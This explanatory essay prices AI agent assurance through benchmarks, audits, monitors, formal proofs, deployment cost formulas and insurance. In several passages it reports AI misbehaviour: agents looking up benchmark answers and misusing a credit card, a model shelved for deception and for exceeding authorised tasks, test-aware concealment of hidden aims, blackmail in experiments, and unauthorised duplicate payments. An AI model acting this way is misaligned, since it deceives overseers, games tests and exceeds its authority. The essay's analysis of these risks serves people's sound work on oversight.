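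*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects prices for a wider range of tests. Dividing each total by the number of items gives these figures:

| Benchmark | One item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | A set of questions | $2 to $260 |
| ScienceAgentBench | A data-analysis task | Under 1 cent to $0.75 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing a reported software fault | $0.08 to $32 |
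| RE-Bench | An AI research problem, up to 8 hours | $20 to $120 |
| MLE-Bench | A machine-learning contest, 24 hours | About $73 |
| PaperBench | Replicating a research paper, 12 hours | About $475 |

The hours are the agent's running time. A HELM set contains many questions, so a single question costs far less than the figure in the table's first row. Longer items generally cost more, but the choice of model matters about as much as the type of task. In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that tasks from simulated multi-week business projects cost about $0.04 each with DeepSeek V4 Flash and over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 91 of these tasks, so a full set costs roughly $4 to $2,800, depending on the model.

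The cost of testing the best models seems to be rising, but the evidence that it has doubled is weak. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June on its main index, which combines several benchmarks. The model's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $7.63 per task on a later version of the index. But Artificial Analysis had made the tasks harder in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra got the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 for $3.26 per task.

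The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If both triple in a year, the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's stays the same. If cost grows faster, agents become less competitive on their longest tasks, and testing them on those tasks costs more per hour of human work replaced. Ord's question can't be answered from the table, because its rows use different models and amounts of computing.

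Testing agents on long tasks can be expensive. METR (2026) set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had spent over $10,000 by the time it reported on six long runs. The agents' experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents always had four servers of AI chips available and probably used them wastefully. Some of the apparent progress was noise. When METR retested the final programs from the two older models it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the programs were no faster than the starting point.

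### Human baselines and grading

To judge an agent's result, testers often pay people to do the same task. METR values a skilled person's time at $150 an hour in its NanoGPT study. At that rate, the 71 expert attempts in RE-Bench's human baseline would cost about $85,000 if each took the full eight hours. One pass by an agent costs $140 to $840. Testers pay for the baseline only once, but they need a new one when the tasks become too easy for agents.

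METR tests how long a task AI agents can complete half the time, and it has already run short of long enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set, but by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If it wrote 100 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people attempt every one, their work would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.8 million before any agent was tested. For some tasks, METR already relies on experts' estimates of how long people would take, which are much cheaper but less accurate.

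Grading is cheap when a program can do it, but otherwise it can cost more than the agent's work. In PaperBench, an agent's attempt to reproduce one paper cost about $400 in fees. Grading the attempt cost $66 with a small AI model as judge and about $830 with a stronger one. Another version of the benchmark costs $10 per paper to grade because it checks only the code, without running it to see whether it reproduces the paper's results.

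Setting up and supervising a test takes time too. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, or about $6,000 at METR's rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people review the runs in which the agent may have cheated.

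That review is worth paying for. When Kapoor and colleagues used an AI model to help search the records of their runs, they found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one of their agents had received data from the test, so they had to discard results they had already paid for.

### The price of a reliability claim

Most published benchmark scores come from very few runs per task. Running every task in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, but repeated runs show how reliable an agent is. The Hugging Face article reports that success on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% to 25% when agents had to complete the same task eight times in a row.

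If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, an agent would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The actual figure of 25% means that agents nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others. METR found the same pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take people about two hours. It always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers therefore learn little about how often an agent will fail on new tasks by repeating the same ones. They need more tasks, and good tasks are expensive to write.

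Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 different tasks under the failure-free test. Running them would cost $93,000 at $31 each, the highest rate for the business projects, or $1.4 million at PaperBench's $475 each. Those figures exclude writing the tasks and finding the right answers. Doing that for 3,000 tasks would be an enormous undertaking compared with METR's set of about 170. METR gives a similar reason for not estimating the length of task at which agents succeed 99% of the time.

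Shrinking benchmarks reduces the cost of testing but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can cut the computing for question-answering tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests the factor is only 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for tests in which the agent trains a model. A hundred well-chosen questions may also be enough to rank two models, but they are too few to show that either fails less than once in 1,000 times.

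### A test for agents that pay

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested a problem close to the invoice company's. It gave 12 models a budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid with a digital currency, and a program compared every payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report. Each task cost about $0.07 to $1.97 to run, depending on the model, so testing a model on all 80 cost roughly $6 to $160.

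For that small sum, the test showed that agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A company that switched from Opus to Sonnet to save money could have a much worse buyer without knowing it, although both models come from the same developer. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers change the model behind a name without telling customers. At these prices, the company could afford to run the test every week.

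The test is much weaker as evidence that an agent is safe. The three best models each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 7%. Each model attempted each task once, with small budgets. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway used to reach the models. They therefore have an interest in agents that buy things, though most of the agents did not do well in the test.

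Running the 30,000 tasks that the invoice company needs for its one-in-10,000 target would cost about $2,100 to $59,000 at the benchmark's prices. The clerk's 500 hours a year would cost $20,000 at $40 an hour, so the computing for one full test would cost between about a tenth of that amount and three times that amount. With a cheap model, preparing 30,000 realistic invoices with known right answers would cost more than the computing.

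Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 research questions, which were harder to grade. An AI model scored the answers, and the researchers then reviewed every score by hand. A five-minute review at $150 an hour would cost $12.50, while the most expensive model answered a question for about $2.70. An owner may therefore find it cheaper to test an AI's payments than its reports, because a program can check the record a payment leaves.

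### Acting more and knowing more

Some of the growth in testing budgets comes from models becoming more capable, rather than more autonomous. A model that is better at chemistry has to be tested with harder questions, written by better-paid experts, and checked for whether it will help somebody make a weapon. Its developer would need those tests even if the model could only answer questions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 includes both kinds of spending, since it covers programming puzzles as well as airline bookings.

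Testing an AI system that takes actions adds three main expenses. The agent takes many steps per task, and each step uses computing power. Someone has to build a realistic environment for it, such as the simulated email, sales and accounting programs in AutomationBench, a benchmark of 657 office tasks. Testers also have to check what the agent did along the way as well as what it produced. For example, an agent in Chen and colleagues' test could value a company correctly after paying twice for the same document. AutomationBench gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule while doing it, and GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6% of the tasks under that condition.

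Even this cost comes mostly from longer and more complex tasks rather than from greater authority. In nearly all of these benchmarks, the agent works alone from start to finish, so they don't compare it with an agent that needs approval. Adding an approval step would probably barely change the computing cost of each task. According to the catch-rate multiplier, it would mainly change how many tasks the testers needed.

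### Four levels of audit

Benchmarks test a model's behaviour, while an audit can also examine the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the leading developers and gives rough prices.

| Level | Length | Rough price | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
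| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

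These levels grade how confident the auditors can be, not how much the system may do alone. A chatbot could have a level 4 audit while an agent with access to a bank account has a level 1 audit. The prices therefore roughly show what more confidence costs, not what more autonomy costs. An owner might want more confidence when delegating more to a system.

These estimates are also guesses, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty". Nobody had yet carried out an audit at level 3 or 4, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research. They have reason to know what such work costs, but they would also benefit if more companies bought it.

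At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the price of a level 1 audit would cover 2,000 to 4,000 hours of skilled work if none of the money went on computing. The auditors would run private tests, interview staff and do limited red-teaming (attacking or misleading the system to find its failures), but they would still rely heavily on what the company told them. The extra money for a level 2 audit mostly buys access and time to check the company's statements. The auditors would repeat some of the company's tests, attack the system much more thoroughly, and look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests.

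Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. A developer that released four major versions a year and bought a new level 1 audit for each would pay $1.2 to $2.4 million, more than the starting price of level 2. Continuous monitoring may then be cheaper, even though its annual price looks higher.

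These sums are small for a leading developer. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 to $100 million, so one level 1 audit would add about 0.3 to 1.2%, which the developer can spread over all its customers. The invoice company would benefit from such an audit, but it would still have to test its own agent with its own suppliers and bank permissions, and it could spread the cost of that testing over only 10,000 invoices.

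### When a model fails

The largest cost of a test can come from acting on the result. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because of safety concerns. Reuters (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision partly to the model's deception and its trouble staying within authorised tasks.

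These faults were closely related to the model's main selling point. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra especially in handling tasks without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions matters much more when a model works unsupervised than when a user approves each step. The case is therefore better evidence about autonomy than most testing budgets are, although deception would be a fault in a chatbot too.

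OpenAI has not published what the decision cost. If a better model would have brought in an extra $50 million (an invented figure) of profit a month, a one-month delay would cost as much as dozens of level 2 audits at their minimum price. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and the delay was probably short, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI could weigh the lost profit against whatever harm the shelved model would have done, but nobody can now observe that harm.

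In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Part of such a delay comes from running the tests, which more staff and computing can speed up. The rest comes from fixing the problems the tests find. A developer could avoid that part by lowering its standards, but the unfixed problems would then add to the residual loss, much of it borne by other people.

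### Can any budget buy the required evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that more behavioural testing can't support some of the claims regulators want. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden aims or that it won't escape human control. But testers mostly observe what a model does. A model that hides an aim whenever it is being tested will produce the same test results as a model without one, so more clean tests don't help distinguish the two.

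The failure-free formula assumes that a system fails as often in the test as in use, and this argument is strongest when that assumption is false. Suppose a model would misbehave in one task in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will fail only once in 10,000 test tasks, so testers need 30,000 tasks instead of 3,000 to expose it. If it recognises 99% of tests, they need 300,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Cost therefore grows without limit only when recognition is perfect. Otherwise, spending more on testing still produces some evidence, as does making the tests more realistic.

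Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties with moderate consequences, such as bias or a specific ability. Paying only invoices that match an approved order is one such property, provided the agent isn't deliberately concealing anything. The owner of an invoice agent can therefore learn a good deal from ordinary tests, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe can't rely on them alone.

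One response is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a simple program, called a linear probe, to recognise patterns there that accompany deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with access to a model's internals did better at uncovering a hidden aim than a team with less access.

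Even a probe that accurate leaves work for people. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 99 of them along with 999 honest ones, so reviewers would have to examine about 11 flagged answers for each real case, which is still far less work than reading all 100,000. But researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on deception they already know about, and other studies have found related methods fragile. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Outside auditors also rarely get the access they would need, and a bigger testing budget doesn't give it to them.

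Another reply is that regulators could ask for evidence about harm instead of evidence about hidden aims. In experiments that gave models conflicting goals, some resorted to blackmail, but this was much less common when they had a way to escalate their concerns. Seth and Sankarapu object that such controls compensate for a tendency whose cause remains unknown. That objection is serious when a single failure would be a disaster, but the owner of an agent with a small payment limit may reasonably care only that the losses are low.

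Watching agents at work would help with both kinds of claim, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

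## Ways of making assurance cheaper

An owner who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still limit what the agent can do. Suppose the invoice company tells its bank to refuse any payment by the agent above $500 and to cap the agent's total payments at $10,000 a day. Even if the agent sent every payment to thieves, the company would lose at most $10,000 a day until someone noticed. The total would be about $10,000 if someone reads the bank statement every morning, but it could be $300,000 if the company waits 30 days for suppliers to complain.

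If the bank limits the agent's payments, testers no longer have to show that a million-dollar mistake is rare, because the bank would block it. The clerk pays the larger invoices herself, and if those are 5% of the total, her work falls from 500 hours a year to 25. The limits don't make the agent more accurate, though, and a thief who learns about them can send many small invoices. The company could also hold each payment for a day so that it can cancel mistakes, but this helps only with mistakes that someone finds within the day.

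Computers can check access limits very cheaply. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that automatic logic solvers run a billion times a day as part of the security controls for Amazon's cloud storage. The solvers are fast and predictable because they handle only questions in a simple logical language, so they can check whether a program may open a folder but not whether a supplier is honest.

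### Small monitors for complex systems

Engineers can reduce the cost of assuring a robot by putting a small, simple program, called a monitor, in charge of its more complex software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store under such a monitor. The monitor slows the robot if the radiation reading passes one threshold and, at a higher threshold, stops it until someone retrieves it. This rule stays the same however complicated the navigation software becomes, so engineers can concentrate their most rigorous work on the monitor, the sensor and the brakes.

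Aviation figures give a rough idea of how much work a monitor could save. At Harpia's five lines a day, 100,000 lines of Level A software would take 20,000 working days. If only a 5,000-line monitor had to meet Level A, and engineers could write the rest at Level D at 40 lines a day, the total would be 3,375 days. Regulators may not allow such a large reduction. The US military's matrix requires the highest level of rigour for a controller whose failure could kill, even if an independent monitor has time to stop it.

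Testers can measure a monitor's catch rate more easily than a human checker's, because they can plant hundreds of faults without boredom affecting the result. If the monitor caught 300 in a row, that would support a catch rate of 99% for faults like those. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which monitors detected planted faults in a robotic arm meant for grasping space debris. Such results may not carry over to faults that nobody thought to plant.

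Many dangers are harder to detect than radiation. For example, a driverless car developed for Europe might meet a Chinese road sign, and its monitor would have to detect that the car was outside the conditions its developers had prepared it for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for this, many of which rely on machine learning. A monitor that uses machine learning is no longer a simple program, and its developers have to assure it too.

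The system also needs a safe way to stop. The inspection robot can stand still, but an aircraft can't. Pulling over is usually a sensible response for a car, but it was the wrong one when Cruise's car had a pedestrian underneath it.

### Machine-checked proof

A monitor may be small enough for engineers to prove that it works. They state mathematically what the monitor must do and write a proof that it does so, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid. Unlike tests, a proof can cover every possible input.

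The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices, and seL4 can confine the damage from attacks in the less privileged code around it (Andronick, *seL4 & Family*, 2018). Its developers first completed the proof in 2009, and the work exposed 144 bugs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research, and that a second attempt would take less than ten. At Harpia's rate, the same amount of Level A code would take about eight. For people who had the tools, proof therefore already took close to the same amount of work as conventional certification.

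AI agents have since made proofs much faster to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its agents took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof filled about 15,000 pages. The agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument.

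Proofs about software now take less effort too. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported a system that completed up to 77.6% of a set of seL4 proofs and cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI methods as far from scaling to large projects. By the autumn, two MIT researchers had used Claude to formally verify a whole kernel, xv6, which universities use for teaching (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

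| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 of C, of which the proof covered 7,500 | 6,657 of C and assembly |
| Lines of proof | 200,000, written by hand | 1.6 million, written by AI or generated by tools |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Cost of a later change | About a person-year for one new feature | Median of 35 minutes of agent time |

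Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent less than a person-year. The Claude subscriptions cost under $3,000, plus the rent of some cloud computers. At $150 an hour, the researchers' time would be worth up to $245,000, or about $37 per line. Trustworthy Systems quotes an old rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification to a high security grade. The comparison somewhat favors xv6, because its kernel already existed, while seL4's total includes designing and writing the kernel. The costs of changing the two kernels also differ in kind, since most of xv6's changes were mechanical. Still, these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

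#### What a proof leaves open

Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. Even if the invoice company's software were proved to meet its requirement, it would pay the thief with the new account number.

The xv6 theorem has gaps of its own. It limits what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy the theorem. It also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. People can find such gaps without reading the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they have to understand the theorem. Its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines.

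The checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, the checker that Anthropic and Axiom used. Lean's logical definition of one text function did not match the compiled code, and the security firm used the mismatch to make a nonsense proof appear valid. A list of the proof's assumptions would have shown that it relied on the compiler. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, recommends further tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the more general point that AI has changed the cost of producing a proof but does not by itself change the cost of trusting one.

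No one has mathematically defined a good decision by a language model. Donaldson's current project aims to prove that the software that runs a model correctly computes its next word. Such a proof would rule out some serious faults, but the model could still recommend paying the wrong supplier.

A proof can, however, guarantee limits on what an unproved program does. The xv6 theorem covers programs that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can print anything on the screen but can change only the files they were explicitly given. An owner could confine an AI agent in a similar way, and the proof would remain valid however badly the agent behaved.

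### AI as tester

Finding a flaw doesn't require a complete specification. HAWK, a candidate for a US digital-signature standard, had been through two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected effort of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

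At $150 an hour, $100,000 buys about 667 hours of skilled work. The earlier reviewers missed the flaw, but nobody has published how many hours they spent, so the saving can't be calculated. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the attack as an extension of well-known tools, which suggests that AI could find similar flaws in other designs that experts have approved.

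Checking the result was easy because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, can't be checked this way because it is still far too slow to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, so much of the work had shifted from discovery to human checking.

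A report that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model at first refused to work on AES because it thought improvement was impossible, and one of the agents working on HAWK rejected the crucial idea before another pursued it. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and an AI tester finds 80% of such flaws. A clean report lowers the chance to about 17%. A clean report from a second, independent tester would lower it to about 4%, but if the second tester misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at about 17%.

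An AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, even if their models come from different companies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer related questions consistently. Several models from different companies failed the same questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Overall, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. An AI reviewer that reads the same scanned invoice as the agent might therefore misread the same digit. Comparing the payment with the supplier's stored bank details would be a cheaper and more independent check.

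### Simulation and evidence that survives a change

Simulators let testers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. But testers can't simply count those runs toward a failure-free test, because some failures may never occur in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out ice, a million clean runs provide no evidence about driving on ice. Farrell and colleagues give an example from the debris-grasping arm, where requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

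Good simulation can reduce real-world testing by giving assessors more confidence before that testing begins. In Zhao and colleagues' method for driverless cars, raising this initial confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the required test-driving distance by about three-quarters. To justify the increase, the developer has to show that the simulator resembles reality.

One way to check a model of a computer is to run the same tests on the model and a reference machine and compare the results. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, whose proof depends on such a model, wrote 77 tests, compared the model with three reference machines where possible, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model carried out disk requests in order, while one of the reference machines sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and then repaired the proofs that depended on it. Such tests can't show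 that no differences remain, and the reference machine may also be wrong. In this case it was an emulator, a program that imitates a computer.

When a system changes, developers can save money by working out which evidence is still valid. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose an assurance argument that links each claim to its evidence and to the estimated cost of renewing it. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and gather new evidence only for the last two groups. Monitors can also reopen a claim while the system is running. The researchers have built a tool that updates part of the argument automatically, but the savings depend on nobody overlooking a link between a change and a claim.

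The xv6 project shows how much time can be saved when a computer finds the broken links. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 updates to the kernel, which took a total of 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's agent time. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new code changed the specification as well as moving the program around in memory.

A language model is harder to divide into separate parts. When the invoice company's supplier replaces the model, any of the agent's behaviour may change, so the company has to repeat its tests of that behaviour. But its evidence that the bank enforces the payment limits remains valid. The company therefore has less to retest when it relies more on limits outside the model.

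Most of the measured savings come from work that a computer can check, and AI does less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. If AI also stays weaker at judgement, deciding whether to trust a new supplier will still take much of a clerk's time, even as checking that an invoice matches an order keeps getting cheaper.

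## Pricing safety into the deployment of an AI agent

A company that is deciding how much authority to give an agent can put a yearly price on each option. It adds up what it spends on tests, what it spends on review, and the loss from errors that get past both:

yearly cost = 3*k*/*p* + *rN* + *Np*(1 − *c*)*L*

As in the first invoice example, *N* is the number of payments a year, *c* is the clerk's catch rate and *L* is the average loss from a wrong payment. The failure-free test takes about 3/*p* cases to rule out an error rate of *p*. Each case costs *k*, and each review costs *r*. When the agent acts alone, *r* and *c* are zero.

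Suppose the invoice company has grown to 100,000 payments a year, and that a wrong payment loses $2,000, a test case costs $5, and a review costs $3 and catches 90% of errors. Tests have shown that the agent gets fewer than one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the company cautiously assumes an error rate of exactly one in 1,000.

| Arrangement | Tests | Review | Residual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
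| Approval: the clerk reviews every payment | $15,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 | $335,000 |
| Unproven autonomy: the agent acts alone at one error per 1,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $215,000 |
| Proven autonomy: the agent acts alone after proof of one error per 10,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $170,000 |

Approval and proven autonomy leave the same residual loss, but the clerk costs $300,000 and the extra tests cost $135,000. The clerk catches nine errors in ten, but each $3 review prevents only $1.80 of expected loss. Reviewing every payment would pay for itself if the agent made more than one error per 600 payments, or if each wrong payment cost more than about $3,330.

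Reviewing some payments can still be worthwhile. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule that a person should step in when the expected loss avoided is at least the cost of stepping in. If a tenth of the payments carry 80% of the expected loss, reviewing only that tenth costs $30,000 and prevents $144,000 of loss. The total falls to $101,000, which is lower than the total for any of the three arrangements in the table.

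### Volume and updates

A test costs the same however many payments follow it, while the clerk's wages grow with every payment. Proven autonomy is therefore cheaper than approval only above 45,000 payments a year, where the clerk's wages, at $3 a payment, equal the extra $135,000 spent on testing. At the company's original 10,000 invoices, approval would cost $47,000 and proven autonomy $152,000.

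If the supplier updates the model four times a year and each update needs a full test, the threshold rises to 180,000 payments. At 100,000 payments, proven autonomy would cost $620,000 and approval would cost $380,000. The company would have good reason to ask its supplier for fewer updates, or to rely on limits outside the model that don't need retesting.

The company can also aim for something between the two error rates. When the agent acts alone, the total is 3*k*/*p* + *NpL*, which is lowest when the two terms are equal:

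*p* = √(3*k* / *NL*)

With these figures, the best target is one error in about 3,650 payments. Tests and residual loss then cost about $55,000 each, or $110,000 together. This lowest total is 2√(3*kNL*), so it grows with the square root of both volume and severity. If each wrong payment cost a hundred times as much, the lowest total would be ten times as high, provided the agent could reach the stricter target.

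### When others bear part of the loss

In the calculation so far, the company pays for every mistake. If suppliers or other outsiders bear half of the losses, unproven autonomy costs the company $115,000 a year and proven autonomy costs it $160,000. The company would choose unproven autonomy to save $45,000 a year, and outsiders would lose $90,000 more than under proven autonomy. This is the incentive behind the unchecked deployment that Catalini and colleagues predict. With these numbers, the company saves money by paying for the stricter proof only if it bears more than three-quarters of the losses.

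### What the totals leave out

The largest cost this estimate omits is engineering. Tests measure an agent's error rate but don't lower it. Getting from one error per 1,000 to one per 10,000 may take a better model, cleaner supplier records or an automatic comparison with stored bank details. Proven autonomy saves $45,000 a year compared with unproven autonomy, enough to pay for 300 hours of engineering at $150 an hour. Compared with approval, it saves $165,000 a year, enough for 1,100 hours.

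If the agent was already making only one error per 10,000, the wrong payments would have cost $20,000 with or without the stricter test. The company would then have spent the extra $135,000 on confirming the error rate without lowering it. That can still be worth the money, since the company didn't know the rate beforehand and wouldn't have let the agent act alone after a bad result.

The sum also leaves out delay, failed tests, and the chance that the clerk catches far fewer errors than assumed. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, approval would cost about $488,000. An expected loss of $200,000 could also mean a hundred small errors over the year or one enormous failure every few decades. The company can budget for frequent small losses, but it may want someone else to bear the risk of a rare, enormous one.

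### Insurance for AI agents

An insurer that could tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one would directly reward the owner for reliability. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest a formula for the premium. It multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. It then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk of failures hitting many customers at once, and divides the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

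Suppose the adjustments make no difference and the margin is 20%. Full cover for the invoice agent's wrong payments would cost $250,000 a year at one error per 1,000 and $25,000 at one per 10,000. The $225,000 difference more than pays for the extra tests. Other kinds of insurance already reward precautions. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers' premiums vary by up to about 40% depending on the findings of engineering reports.

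Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, so Trout's proposal to expand that market deserves some scepticism. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who proposed it, but the claim that insurers can measure an agent's reliability well enough needs evidence.

#### What insurers sell

In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American firms that use agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gives unsafe outputs. In one of Cowbell's examples, which closely resembles the invoice agent, an accounts-payable agent misreads approval statuses and pays duplicate invoices and cancelled orders without human sign-off, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning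 the money. When Cowbell assesses a customer, it considers how autonomous the customer's AI tools are and how the customer monitors and governs them. The launch report gives no premium or limit.

Larger firms can buy more cover. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that its policy would pay up to $25 million per organisation, and Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on the market at $50 million. They describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow in coverage, with limits a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need.

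Premiums are much harder to find. One promotional site, agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, lists premiums of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, depending on autonomy, sector and the customer's governance. It names no author and shows no sample of policies, so the range is only a rough hint. If it's right, customers pay 0.3 to 0.9% of the maximum payout each year.

A $45,000 premium can't cover $200,000 of expected losses a year. An insurer charging that little has to leave routine mistakes to the customer, usually through a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. With a $10,000 deductible, the invoice company would recover nothing for a single $2,000 error. If one bad update caused 50 such errors, the company would recover $90,000 under a contract that treated them as one loss but nothing under one that treated them as 50. Trout and colleagues warn that contract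 terms on this point are notoriously hard to interpret and that the usual tests, such as whether the losses were close together in time and place, fit software badly.

#### Certification

AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and audits against it. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist sees this as a third way to improve safety, because government rules are hard to get right and companies were already weakening their voluntary promises. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy backed by the standard. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

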